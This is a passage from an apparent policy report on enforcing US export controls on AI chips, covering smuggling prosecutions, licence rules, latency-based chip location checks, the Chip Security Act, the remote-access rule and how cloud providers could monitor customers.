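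The visit also came at least seven months after the shipments of April and May. If the 2,107 servers in the August count had been real and held eight H100s each, they could have completed a training run of 10^25 operations in about 17 days at 40% of peak speed. A perfect inspection in December could have shown that the servers were missing, and perhaps stopped the next shipment, but it could not have prevented a training run on the chips already in China.

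### How the scheme came to light

In their March announcement, prosecutors did not explain what first led them to the scheme. They cited messages on encrypted apps and footage from the warehouse cameras, which the defendants had not meant inspectors to see. In December the attorney general said the investigation had lasted "over a year", so it must have begun before the Commerce Department's visit. The visit probably did not uncover the scheme, then, and officials may have arranged it because they were already suspicious.

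The scheme ran for about two years or more before anyone was charged. Freifeld dates its start to about 2024 and China Economic Review to October 2023, and the arrests came in March 2026. Investigators may have known much earlier and waited to collect evidence. That would strengthen the criminal case, but servers could keep leaving in the meantime.

Nvidia had separately become suspicious of Megaspeed. Oreskovic reports that Nvidia put the company on a do-not-ship list, and Huang has said it did so because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. Nvidia could act without proving what the boxes contained, but a manufacturer's blacklist cannot recover chips that have already shipped, and it applies only to buyers the manufacturer can identify. Shao's alleged method of ordering through his own companies could evade it.

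### Other routes

EconoTimes compares the Super Micro case with four other American prosecutions. The table covers three of them and shows which check each alleged method would defeat.

| Case | Alleged method | Check it would defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa | Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, bought chips bound for China | Confirming that the buyer is a registered company |
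| Los Angeles | Exporters declared Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, which then needed no licence | Reading the export declaration |
| Houston | A warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN | Looking at the label |

None of these methods needs much technical skill. The Tampa buyer would look odd only to someone who asked why a property company wanted AI chips. The Los Angeles shipments would have been harder to spot because their papers appeared valid when they left the country.

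In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over an alleged plan to send chips to China through Thailand, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026). In the autumn, they charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

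These cases are a poor guide to smuggling as a whole, since they include only people investigators found. Methods that work better may never appear in an indictment. But the cases do show that simple deceptions were enough to get large shipments through.

### Licences for five countries

Until November 2026 an exporter could usually send AI chips to Malaysia or Singapore without asking BIS, provided the buyer was not Chinese-owned or otherwise restricted. The seller, who had an interest in making the sale, judged whether the buyer was genuine. The new licence requirement, which covers Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, gives BIS a chance to examine a buyer before the chips leave. Smugglers also gain less from declaring a false destination if that destination requires a licence too.

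If Company-1 had needed a licence, an official who earned no commission would have reviewed its leases, making the check more independent. But the official would still have been reading the same leases, and could have confirmed them only by asking the landlord or sending someone to look. With one officer for the region, BIS cannot visit many sites. The requirement gives BIS more applications to process, and the agency will detect more smuggling only if it has the staff to investigate the doubtful ones.

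Because the rule excludes buyers with headquarters in the United States, large American cloud companies don't need a licence for each data centre they build in the region. BIS can also investigate and punish a company more easily at home. But an American buyer could still be a front for smugglers. Prosecutors say the Florida company in the Tampa case was a front, and smugglers could set up another.

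The exclusion also leaves a gap later in the supply chain. An American server maker could ship to its own subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence. Selling the servers on to a local firm would require one, but BIS would depend on the company to apply. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that people at the server maker itself organised the diversion.

Smugglers can also move to a sixth country. BIS therefore lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the list, and it warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system. Those threats could matter more than the licences because they give local governments a reason to inspect shipments themselves. Malaysian or Thai customs officers can open a container at short notice, while a visiting American would need permission.

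### Rewards for informants

If the Super Micro scheme happened as prosecutors describe, many people must have seen some part of it. Somebody built thousands of replica servers, warehouse staff received them, and drivers took the real ones away. An honest account from any one of these people in May 2025 would have been more useful than the count in August.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay for such accounts. An informant whose original information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30% of the money collected. BIS would have to set up a secure channel for reports, and the bill would protect informants from retaliation. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, but it still needed House approval and the president's signature.

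Informants are especially useful for finding smuggled chips because they can provide evidence that the smuggler doesn't control. Someone who helped pack the boxes knows what was in them, even if the labels are false. An informant can also report a diversion while it is happening, whereas an inspector may arrive months later.

The bill would mainly encourage reports from inside established companies, because the rewards come out of collected fines. A front company may have no assets by the time BIS catches it, and its organisers may be abroad and out of reach, so a warehouse worker who reports it could get nothing. An employee of a large American server maker has much better prospects, because the company can pay a large fine. Established companies would therefore have more reason to investigate their own doubtful sales before an employee reported them.

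Large rewards will also attract mistaken and malicious reports. The bill would require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and to update the informant every 30 days. These deadlines should prevent long delays in following up good tips. But the bill appropriates no new money, so the programme would have to run on fines, which usually arrive long after the investigations that produce them. In the programme's first years, BIS would therefore have to meet the deadlines largely with its existing staff.

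## Checking where a chip is

Besides documents, visits and informants, investigators can use evidence from a working chip. Its owner cannot make a message travel faster than light, so the time the chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed using this limit to check where AI chips are. Nvidia's tracking software now measures signal delay, and a bill before Congress in December 2026 would accept such measurements as one way to show that exported chips have not gone to China.

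### Timing a reply

The check needs a secret key inside the chip and a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place. The server starts a clock and sends the chip a long random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record of which key belongs to which chip. The H100 already has such a key, so checking its location needs new software but no new hardware.

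Because the number is random, the owner cannot have the chip sign replies in advance and leave them on a computer next to the server. The signature stops another chip from answering in its place.

Let d be the straight-line distance from the server to the chip, T the time on the clock and v the speed of the signal. The message has to go there and back, which takes at least 2d / v. Bends in the cable, queues in the network and the signing itself can only make T longer. So T is at least 2d / v, and therefore:

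d ≤ v × T / 2

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. The signal has to reach the chip and return, so if the reply takes T milliseconds, the chip is within about T × 100 km of the sender.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 km away. That rules out Beijing, which is about 4,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight cable. A cautious verifier would assume a faster signal, because radio and satellite signals travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond.

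| Reply time | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance at vacuum speed | What a server in Singapore can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | In or near Singapore, but possibly in Malaysia or Indonesia |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | In the region, and not in China |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | Still not in China |
| 45 ms | 4,500 km | 6,750 km | Could be in Beijing |

A fairly slow reply from a chip in Singapore is enough to rule out China, because the nearest part of China likely to have a data centre, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away. Hanoi is harder because it is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. If signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a chip in Hanoi would have to answer a local server in less than a millisecond to rule out China, and signing the reply may take longer than that. The server could subtract the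 usual signing time, but only if the verifier is sure that nobody can make the chip sign faster.

### Slow replies and silence

An owner can delay a reply or send it by a long route, but cannot make it arrive early. Someone with a chip in Beijing therefore cannot make it look as close as Malaysia, although the owner of a chip in Singapore could make it look as distant as Beijing. The method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because a reply that takes 60 milliseconds may come from China or from a local data centre with a congested connection.

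Most smuggled chips would probably not reply. Whoever receives them can cut them off from outside networks and still train models on them. More servers close to China would not help, since smugglers would not let a chip reveal its location by replying quickly to a server in Hong Kong. The check finds diverted chips only by elimination, so a rule that uses it must require the owner to explain every chip that fails to answer in time. Nuclear inspectors treat a refusal of access in much the same way.

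Chips can also go silent for innocent reasons. If 1% of 100,000 honestly held chips are broken or offline in a given week, the verifier gets 1,000 false alarms. Smuggling should look different from ordinary faults, because whole shipments would go silent together and stay silent. For example, the dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have signed anything. But the buyer could have said that the servers were still in storage, so the rule also needs a deadline for switching on new chips.

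The location check is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. Anyone who copied the key could answer from a computer beside the landmark while the chip ran in another country. Copying a key from a modern chip takes skill and laboratory equipment, but a smuggler has the chip in hand and plenty of time. A copied key hides only one chip, but a flaw in the signing software could affect every chip of that model.

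The verifier also has to trust the servers. Whoever controls one could record false times, and a server that was supposed to be in Singapore but was really in Shenzhen would make chips in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. Using several servers run by different organisations would make this fraud harder.

### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the tool could also indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

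A year later the company presented the tool as an anti-smuggling measure. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the free tool, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Cloud providers must also join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia will also send inspectors to data centres.

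The software estimates a chip's location from communication delays and from telemetry, the routine data that servers send about their condition. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Even if all of them are recent models, they probably provide less than 2% of the world's AI computing capacity.

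Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the location is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from China, but not from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait, which could matter if a licence names a particular site. The article also notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

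Signed replies would be hard for a data-centre operator to fake, but telemetry offers less protection because it passes through the operator's own servers. Nvidia has mixed motives, since it has refused to supply a customer it suspected but loses sales whenever it does so. It can also change a condition of its own contracts at any time. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) notes that the announcement came as Jensen Huang was preparing for questions from Congress about export controls. If BIS relied on the tool, it would be checking Nvidia's sales with Nvidia's own evidence.

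### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks on exported AI chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House bill, introduced on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton led the Senate companion, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. As introduced, the act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require exported chips to have mechanisms that "implement location verification", according to the text on Congress.wiki. A July 2025 House draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) extended the deadline to a year and listed acceptable mechanisms.

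The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a later version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that wanted it in the annual defence bill. Huizenga offered a further revision in June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). By mid-July the Senate's defence bill was expected to include the act too, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report posted by Senator Banks' office. Semafor reported that the White House was opposed.

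The text of the 2027 defence bill appeared on 8 December 2026. The bill would make businesses track their chips to combat smuggling, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip laws included. The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December, and both chambers still had to hold final votes.

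Much of the drafting since 2025 has loosened the act. The March column below follows the passages that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The June version gives the most detail on how the duty would work, though negotiators may have changed it before December.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
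| Standard | Location verification, using feasible techniques | Reliable verification of diversion "to the maximum extent practicable" | Reliable verification, as far as consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reports to BIS | Exporters must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce must require a report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may require such reports |
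| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The change to the reporting duty could matter most. Under the 2025 text, an exporter had to report only after getting credible information that something was wrong. The March version would have made a missing confirmation reportable, after a reasonable time for repairs. That suits a delay check, because a smuggled chip would show up as a missing confirmation, without proof of where it went. Under the June version, Commerce could leave the duty out, and a company that noticed a thousand chips failing to confirm their locations might then have no obligation to tell BIS unless another rule required it.

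The act's standard is vague for Commerce, but it could still lead to clear rules for companies. The phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" is open to argument. The June wording ties the duty to Commerce's own recommendations, so the requirement would be only about as strict as the department wants. Exporters would learn their obligations from the regulations, with a proposal due within 270 days and a final rule within a year. The June text also limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law, even though the final rule could come a year later.

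### What would count as a check

The June version accepts several kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips
- periodic certifications that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable
- signal-based checks through a trusted landmark server
- anything else that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been illegally diverted.

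Commerce can require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, it could require signal checks for a new Malaysian provider and accept a certificate from a large American one. But it could also accept certificates or audits everywhere, in which case the law would not require any chip to respond to a landmark.

Certificates offer the weakest independent verification of these methods, because a company may be vouching for its own chips. The June text partly compensates by requiring an American company to keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

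An audit brings someone to the site, but the definition does not require the auditor to be independent of the buyer and seller. Rehman mainly objects to the word "periodic", which does not require the random or short-notice visits that nuclear inspectors make. Commerce could solve this in its regulations, since a random visit can also be periodic. It could also require auditors to switch servers on rather than count them.

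Rehman also objects to the deadlines. If the president signed the June version at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to require basic mechanisms and until the end of 2028 to finish its first assessment of stronger ones. It would then have up to two more years to require the stronger ones. Commerce could move much faster than these deadlines if it wanted to, but a buyer could do a lot with diverted chips during a four-year wait.

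The duty would also leave out most chips already abroad. It applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it doesn't seem to cover chips that stay with their present owners. Commerce could separately keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and require companies to supply the information. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory, partly because inspectors could use it to verify a future treaty. They would need a list of the chips that should be there to notice that one is missing.

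### The dispute over feasibility, cost and security

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview, Foster said Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when he discussed the technical measures with them. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

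Foster is a co-sponsor recalling private conversations, so his account is not strong evidence on its own. Nvidia's later decision to require location software for some buyers is better evidence. It is hard to argue that a country-level check is infeasible when the largest AI chip company is requiring one. A fairer objection is that the software is untested. Fleet Intelligence began as a tool for customers who wanted to monitor their own chips, and its record with them is weak evidence of how it would perform against a smuggler with money and engineers.

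Opponents also worry that the law would hurt American sales abroad. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that a group of companies disputed this in a letter supporting the bill. Supporters argue that reliable tracking would make it safer to sell sensitive chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. The June version partly adopts this argument by asking Commerce to recommend looser export controls for chips that have the mechanisms. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness, conflict with national security and leave a problem with foreign chips that other export controls have failed to solve. All three conditions must hold, and Congress must get 30 days' notice.

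Signal checks should be cheap to run, since the messages are short and a landmark is an ordinary computer. Most of the expense would probably come from keeping the software secure and following up on chips that don't respond. Audits need people on site, so their cost grows with the number of buildings and visits.

The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the same chips are sold in the United States and allied countries. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn the location of chips in government or military systems, or even disable them. As an example of the risk of disabling, the centre cites a clause in the Senate bill that told officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips function.

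The June version drops that clause and states that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a feature that restricts a chip to certain places, or physical changes to the hardware. This wording does not necessarily forbid Commerce from requiring them. Still, a delay check needs only a signature and a clock, so a manufacturer can provide one without adding a way to turn the chip off. The risk to location data is harder to remove, because tracking software on many thousands of servers gives attackers something new to attack, and a central record of where the chips are would be valuable to steal.

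Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to go further with a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check before the chip can connect. The security objection to such a bill would be stronger, because a fault in the check could stop lawful owners from using their chips.

### Location and use

A chip in Singapore could answer a local landmark server within a millisecond every day while a Chinese company rented it over the internet, because the server times only its own exchange with the chip, not the renter's messages to and from Beijing. The chip's replies would also be just as fast if it changed owners without leaving the building.

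The June version of the Chip Security Act has the same limit. It requires a first study of ways to verify whether chips have been "illegally diverted or accessed", but the duty that follows covers only diversion to a destination of concern. BIS's remote-access rule depends on where a data centre's customers are headquartered, and usually only the data centre's operator has met them.

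## Checking who rents computing power

Renting chips long fell outside US export law, which covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country or change hands abroad. A customer who rents chips sends in data and gets results back, but never receives the machine or a copy of any controlled software. BIS concluded in January 2009 that the law did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client note from the law firm Wiley.

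This caused little trouble until the chip controls of October 2022. From then on, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy a single A100 but could rent thousands of them in Singapore without one. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was an early example. It was renting H100s from Oracle inside the United States, according to a report in The Information summarised in Engadget's *TikTok’s AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips*. It later also turned to a cloud partner in Malaysia, and TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* concludes that the company does not depend on any one route. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be raising China's AI computing power by over 60%.

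Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). That is roughly true for someone training a model. For an enforcer, rented chips ought to be easier to control, because BIS cannot recall a chip from Shenzhen, but a provider can close an account in minutes once it knows whose account to close.

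### Three attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that hackers could misuse. The reporting requirement was based on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on a January 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect. The department does not seem to have issued a final rule on either requirement.

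Ansari treats the 2023 order as a precedent for customer checks on computing, but it is a weak precedent if providers never had to carry out the checks. The proposal would also have left the main gap open, because a Chinese company that identified itself truthfully could have kept renting computing power.

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the export-control statute, so that the Commerce Department could require a licence for rentals of computing power. An earlier version stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. By May 2026 the House had passed a revised version, which still needed the Senate's approval. Industry groups and foreign governments objected to such a broad power over a service that crosses borders, and Carnegie expects that treating a cloud service as an export will raise difficult questions of definition.

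BIS went ahead with the remote-access rule under its existing powers. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, so BIS now has to interpret and enforce a rule it didn't write.

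The rule's licence requirement applies to the chips, either when someone supplies them or when a data centre changes their use, and not to renting itself. Wiley's note therefore describes the rule as narrowing BIS's old position without entirely overturning it.

The rule still applies only to chips that have gone abroad, so it leaves out data centres in the United States. These account for about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips, according to a report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that Rogelberg cites. The report attributes most of that share to ByteDance, which it estimates will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Even if each of the 60,000 counted as only one H100, ByteDance would be renting about 80 times the amount that needs a licence abroad.

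The United States may have a reason to leave this route open. Carnegie suggested in May that Chinese companies prefer third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home. A US agency can also demand an American provider's records without asking another government. But the 2024 proposal would have made those providers keep reliable records of their foreign customers. Without it, US rules are stricter for Chinese customers of a data centre in Johor than for Chinese customers of one in Virginia.

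### Converting the limit into chips

A data centre may provide up to 12,000,000 TPP to these companies without a licence. TPP is a property of each chip, so the operator can simply add it up.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 573 |
| MI350X | about 36,900 | about 325 |

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed, would total 32.4 million TPP, so renting it abroad would now need a licence. DeepSeek could still do the same training on 757 chips without a licence, but it would take about 2.7 times as long.

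This part of the rule is almost as clear as the chip limits it is based on, but it produces odd results because it doesn't account for how long customers use the chips. A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for one hour a day is over the limit, while one who rents 757 around the clock is under it despite getting nine times as many chip-hours.

It is less clear whose chips the operator has to add together. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s in the same building. If the limit applies to each customer, the operator is far below it, but if it applies to all customers together, the operator is a third over the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment to BIS on both the threshold and how computing power is added up. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

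### The other terms

Only the exporter's "knowledge" at the time of the transaction counts, so a server maker that ships in March and first learns of the Chinese customer in June has not broken the rule, though it would need a licence for its next shipment. A data-centre operator that signed the customer's contract can hardly claim not to know who the customer is. But the rule also covers indirect access, where the operator may know very little. If it rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore with forty customers, only the reseller knows how many of the chips go to Chinese companies.

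The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted company. The word "for" matters because a Chinese developer could hire an engineering firm in Dubai to train a model on its behalf. The Dubai firm would pass any check of its ownership, so the provider would also have to ask whom the work was for.

**Headquarters and ultimate parent.** Besides Macau, the restricted places include more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Exporters and data centres have to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in those places, which is more than the licence test requires. A provider may therefore find that Chinese investors own 30% of a Singaporean customer, but that the customer needs no special treatment because its parent is in Singapore.

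ByteDance owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business, which is clearly too little to make it the parent company. A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a Malaysian company is much harder to classify, as is a start-up whose founders moved its registered headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore last year but left most of the staff behind.

**Linked data centres.** The totals for "linked data centers" count together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls that train one model together are clearly linked. Most cloud companies also connect their sites in looser ways, such as backing up one site at another or letting customers move a job when a building is full. It is unclear how much of this makes two sites a unified whole.

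The operator also partly controls the answer. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. An operator could go further and cut the connections between its sites, which would give each site its own allowance of 12,000,000 TPP.

**Commercial recommender systems.** Systems that choose which products or videos to show people don't need a licence. BIS reasons that they pose less of a threat to national security, and the exception spares online shops and social media companies a lot of paperwork. But they are also neural networks, trained on the same chips as language models. ByteDance needs huge amounts of computing for both. It could rent 5,000 H100s to rank videos and switch them overnight to training a language model, without changing the contract, the bill or the number of chips. The exception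 is the only part of the rule that depends on what the customer's programs do, which can't be established from documents.

The 90-day grace period for data centres that already served restricted customers above the limit ends on 17 February 2027. The date is clear, but the threat of "future export restrictions" for missing it is vague. An operator planning to expand would take that threat seriously, while one that already has all the chips it needs has less to lose, at least until they wear out.

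Operators also have to work out whether BIS considers their past conduct legal. For over a decade, the agency's published view was that renting out capacity did not need a licence. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS nevertheless makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the new rule about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese customers. A company that relied on the old opinions could reasonably wonder whether applying for a licence now would prompt an investigation.

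The rule seems to have changed behaviour before BIS had time to enforce it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. A new licence requirement for five countries, which arrived on the same day, may explain part of that. The firm also expects Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029, so it evidently does not think the rule will end the practice.

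### Seven hundred chips from each of two operators

Suppose a Chinese group rents 700 H100s from an operator in Japan and another 700 from an unconnected operator in Brazil. Each site provides 11.1 million TPP, or 92% of the limit. Together they provide nearly twice the limit, but the rule adds up computing power only within one data centre or a set of linked ones. So neither operator appears to need a licence for this customer, even if both know who it is.

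The answer could change if the customer connected the two sites itself and trained a single model across them. The definition concerns how facilities work together, so the customer's own software might make them linked. But the operators couldn't know this, and the customer doesn't supply the chips. US export regulations separately forbid deliberate evasion, so an operator that helped plan the split would risk penalties.

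Splitting a training run between distant sites is technically harder, because a connection between Japan and Brazil is far slower than the cables between chips in one building. Engineers can reduce the traffic by having the sites compare results less often, usually with some loss of efficiency. It is easier to have one site train the model while the other generates synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning, since the two would need to exchange only text and an occasional copy of the model. Running a finished model is even easier to split, because each copy serves its own users. SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese developers may move training home and run their models overseas. Small, separate rentals would suit that overseas work well.

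With 1,400 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, the group could perform 10^25 operations in about seven months. If it found ten such operators, it would need six weeks.

### What a provider can see

Cloud providers already collect much of the evidence a regulator would want, because they need it to bill customers and catch fraud. Ansari rates this as the most readily available form of monitoring. Customers have more control over some of these records than others.

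| Record | What it shows | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership papers | Who signed the contract and who is said to own the company | Use a front company |
| Chip-hours and bills | The most computation the customer can have done | Divide the work among accounts or providers |
| Power use | Whether the chips are working, and how steadily | Run pointless calculations or pause at intervals |
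| Network traffic | Whether the chips work as one group, and how much data goes in and out | Send meaningless data |

Chip-hours are the most reliable of these. A customer with 700 H100s for 30 days has used 504,000 chip-hours. That allows at most 1.8 × 10^24 operations at peak speed on 16-bit numbers, and about 7 × 10^23 at 40% of peak speed. The provider can calculate this from its own records without looking at the customer's data or code. It would need to see the work to say what the operations were for, and few customers would agree to that.

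To apply the remote-access limit, the provider needs to know only how many chips a customer rents and who the customer is. It knows the number of chips for certain, but relies on the customer's own documents to establish identity. Better monitoring of power or traffic would therefore do little to help enforce the main part of the rule. It would help mostly with the recommender exception and any future rule about training.

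### Recognising the work from outside

Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks at nearly constant power, while a model that serves the public is usually busier by day than by night. Programs can learn to recognise such patterns. Ansari reports that classifiers using the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a university computing centre, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers used measurements of power and network bandwidth for the whole cluster, and of core and memory use for each chip.

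The people whose computing jobs went into that dataset had no reason to hide their work. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers would do against customers who disguise theirs, and accuracy also falls when a customer splits training among several providers. If idling a tenth of its chips every night were enough to make a training run look like a public service, a customer would lose only a few per cent of its computing time to the disguise.

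Power readings alone are weaker evidence. A climate simulation can draw as much electricity as a training run, and just as steadily. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms, so a regulator could not yet estimate how many honest customers it would wrongly flag. If violators are rare, most of the customers a classifier flags will be honest, even if it is 95% accurate.

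The recommender exception is harder to apply because the provider has to tell one kind of AI from another, while these classifiers only had to separate AI training from other computing. Recommender systems often have a distinctive pattern because they look up entries in enormous tables, which tends to use a lot of memory for each calculation. Ansari mentions a related signal from a RAND study, the share of a chip's instructions that combine a multiplication with an addition. Both signals could help with an honest customer, but a dishonest one could run a real recommender on some of the chips and a language model on the rest, and the provider would have to watch every chip to notice.

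### Adding up what several providers know

Each operator in the example above knows that its customer has 700 chips, but neither knows about the other's rental. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that providers track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. This works within one company, but someone has to collect the figures from all providers to find a customer who has divided its work among them.

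In the simplest scheme, every provider would tell a central office about each customer above some reporting level, and the office would add up the totals for each ultimate parent company. The level determines how easily a customer can avoid being reported. If providers report anyone with 76 or more H100s, a tenth of the limit, a customer could exceed the limit unreported by renting 75 from each of eleven providers. If they report anyone who rents a full server of eight chips, the customer would need 109 providers, which is hardly practical.

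The lower level also covers many more customers, including university laboratories, hospitals and small start-ups that rent eight chips at a time. Their reports would contain no data or code, but a sudden jump in a company's chip-hours could reveal to a competitor that the company had begun training a new model. The central office would hold a list of nearly everyone doing serious AI work, which thieves and foreign intelligence services would want. Other governments would also object to a US agency collecting such a list of their companies.

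A better design would keep most customers' names from the office. Providers could replace each parent company's registration number with a code, using a secret key so that nobody could work out the company from public registers. The office would add up the chips under each code and ask for a name only when a total passed the limit, so honest small customers would give up little privacy. Exempting customers with fewer than 76 chips at any one provider would protect them further, but a patient customer could then exceed the limit undetected by using eleven providers.

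Pooling does not help if the names are wrong, because a group that rents through two front companies, with different directors and owners on paper, will appear under two codes.

### The record of banks

Banks have faced the same difficulties for much longer. American banks have to identify their customers, find out who owns any corporate customers and report suspicious activity. They also have to report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress made it a crime to split a deposit to avoid that report, even if the money is lawful. The remote-access rule has no equivalent ban on dividing rentals.

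Anti-money-laundering rules for banks have had discouraging results. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize well under 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Banks send the US Treasury several million suspicious activity reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after prosecutors found that it had left trillions of dollars of transactions unmonitored while examiners were supervising it.

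In some ways, a cloud provider can check its customers more easily than a bank can. Few customers rent hundreds of AI chips, so a provider can study each one. A large rental also lasts for weeks, which leaves time to ask questions, while a bank transfer takes seconds. But unlike banks, cloud providers have no examiners, and the November rule doesn't create any.

Both kinds of business are vulnerable to front companies. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and wrote to thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for a fee. Almost half of the replies included no request for proper identification, although international standards required it. Someone who obtains a company this way can present a cloud provider with genuine registration papers.

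### Who checks the provider

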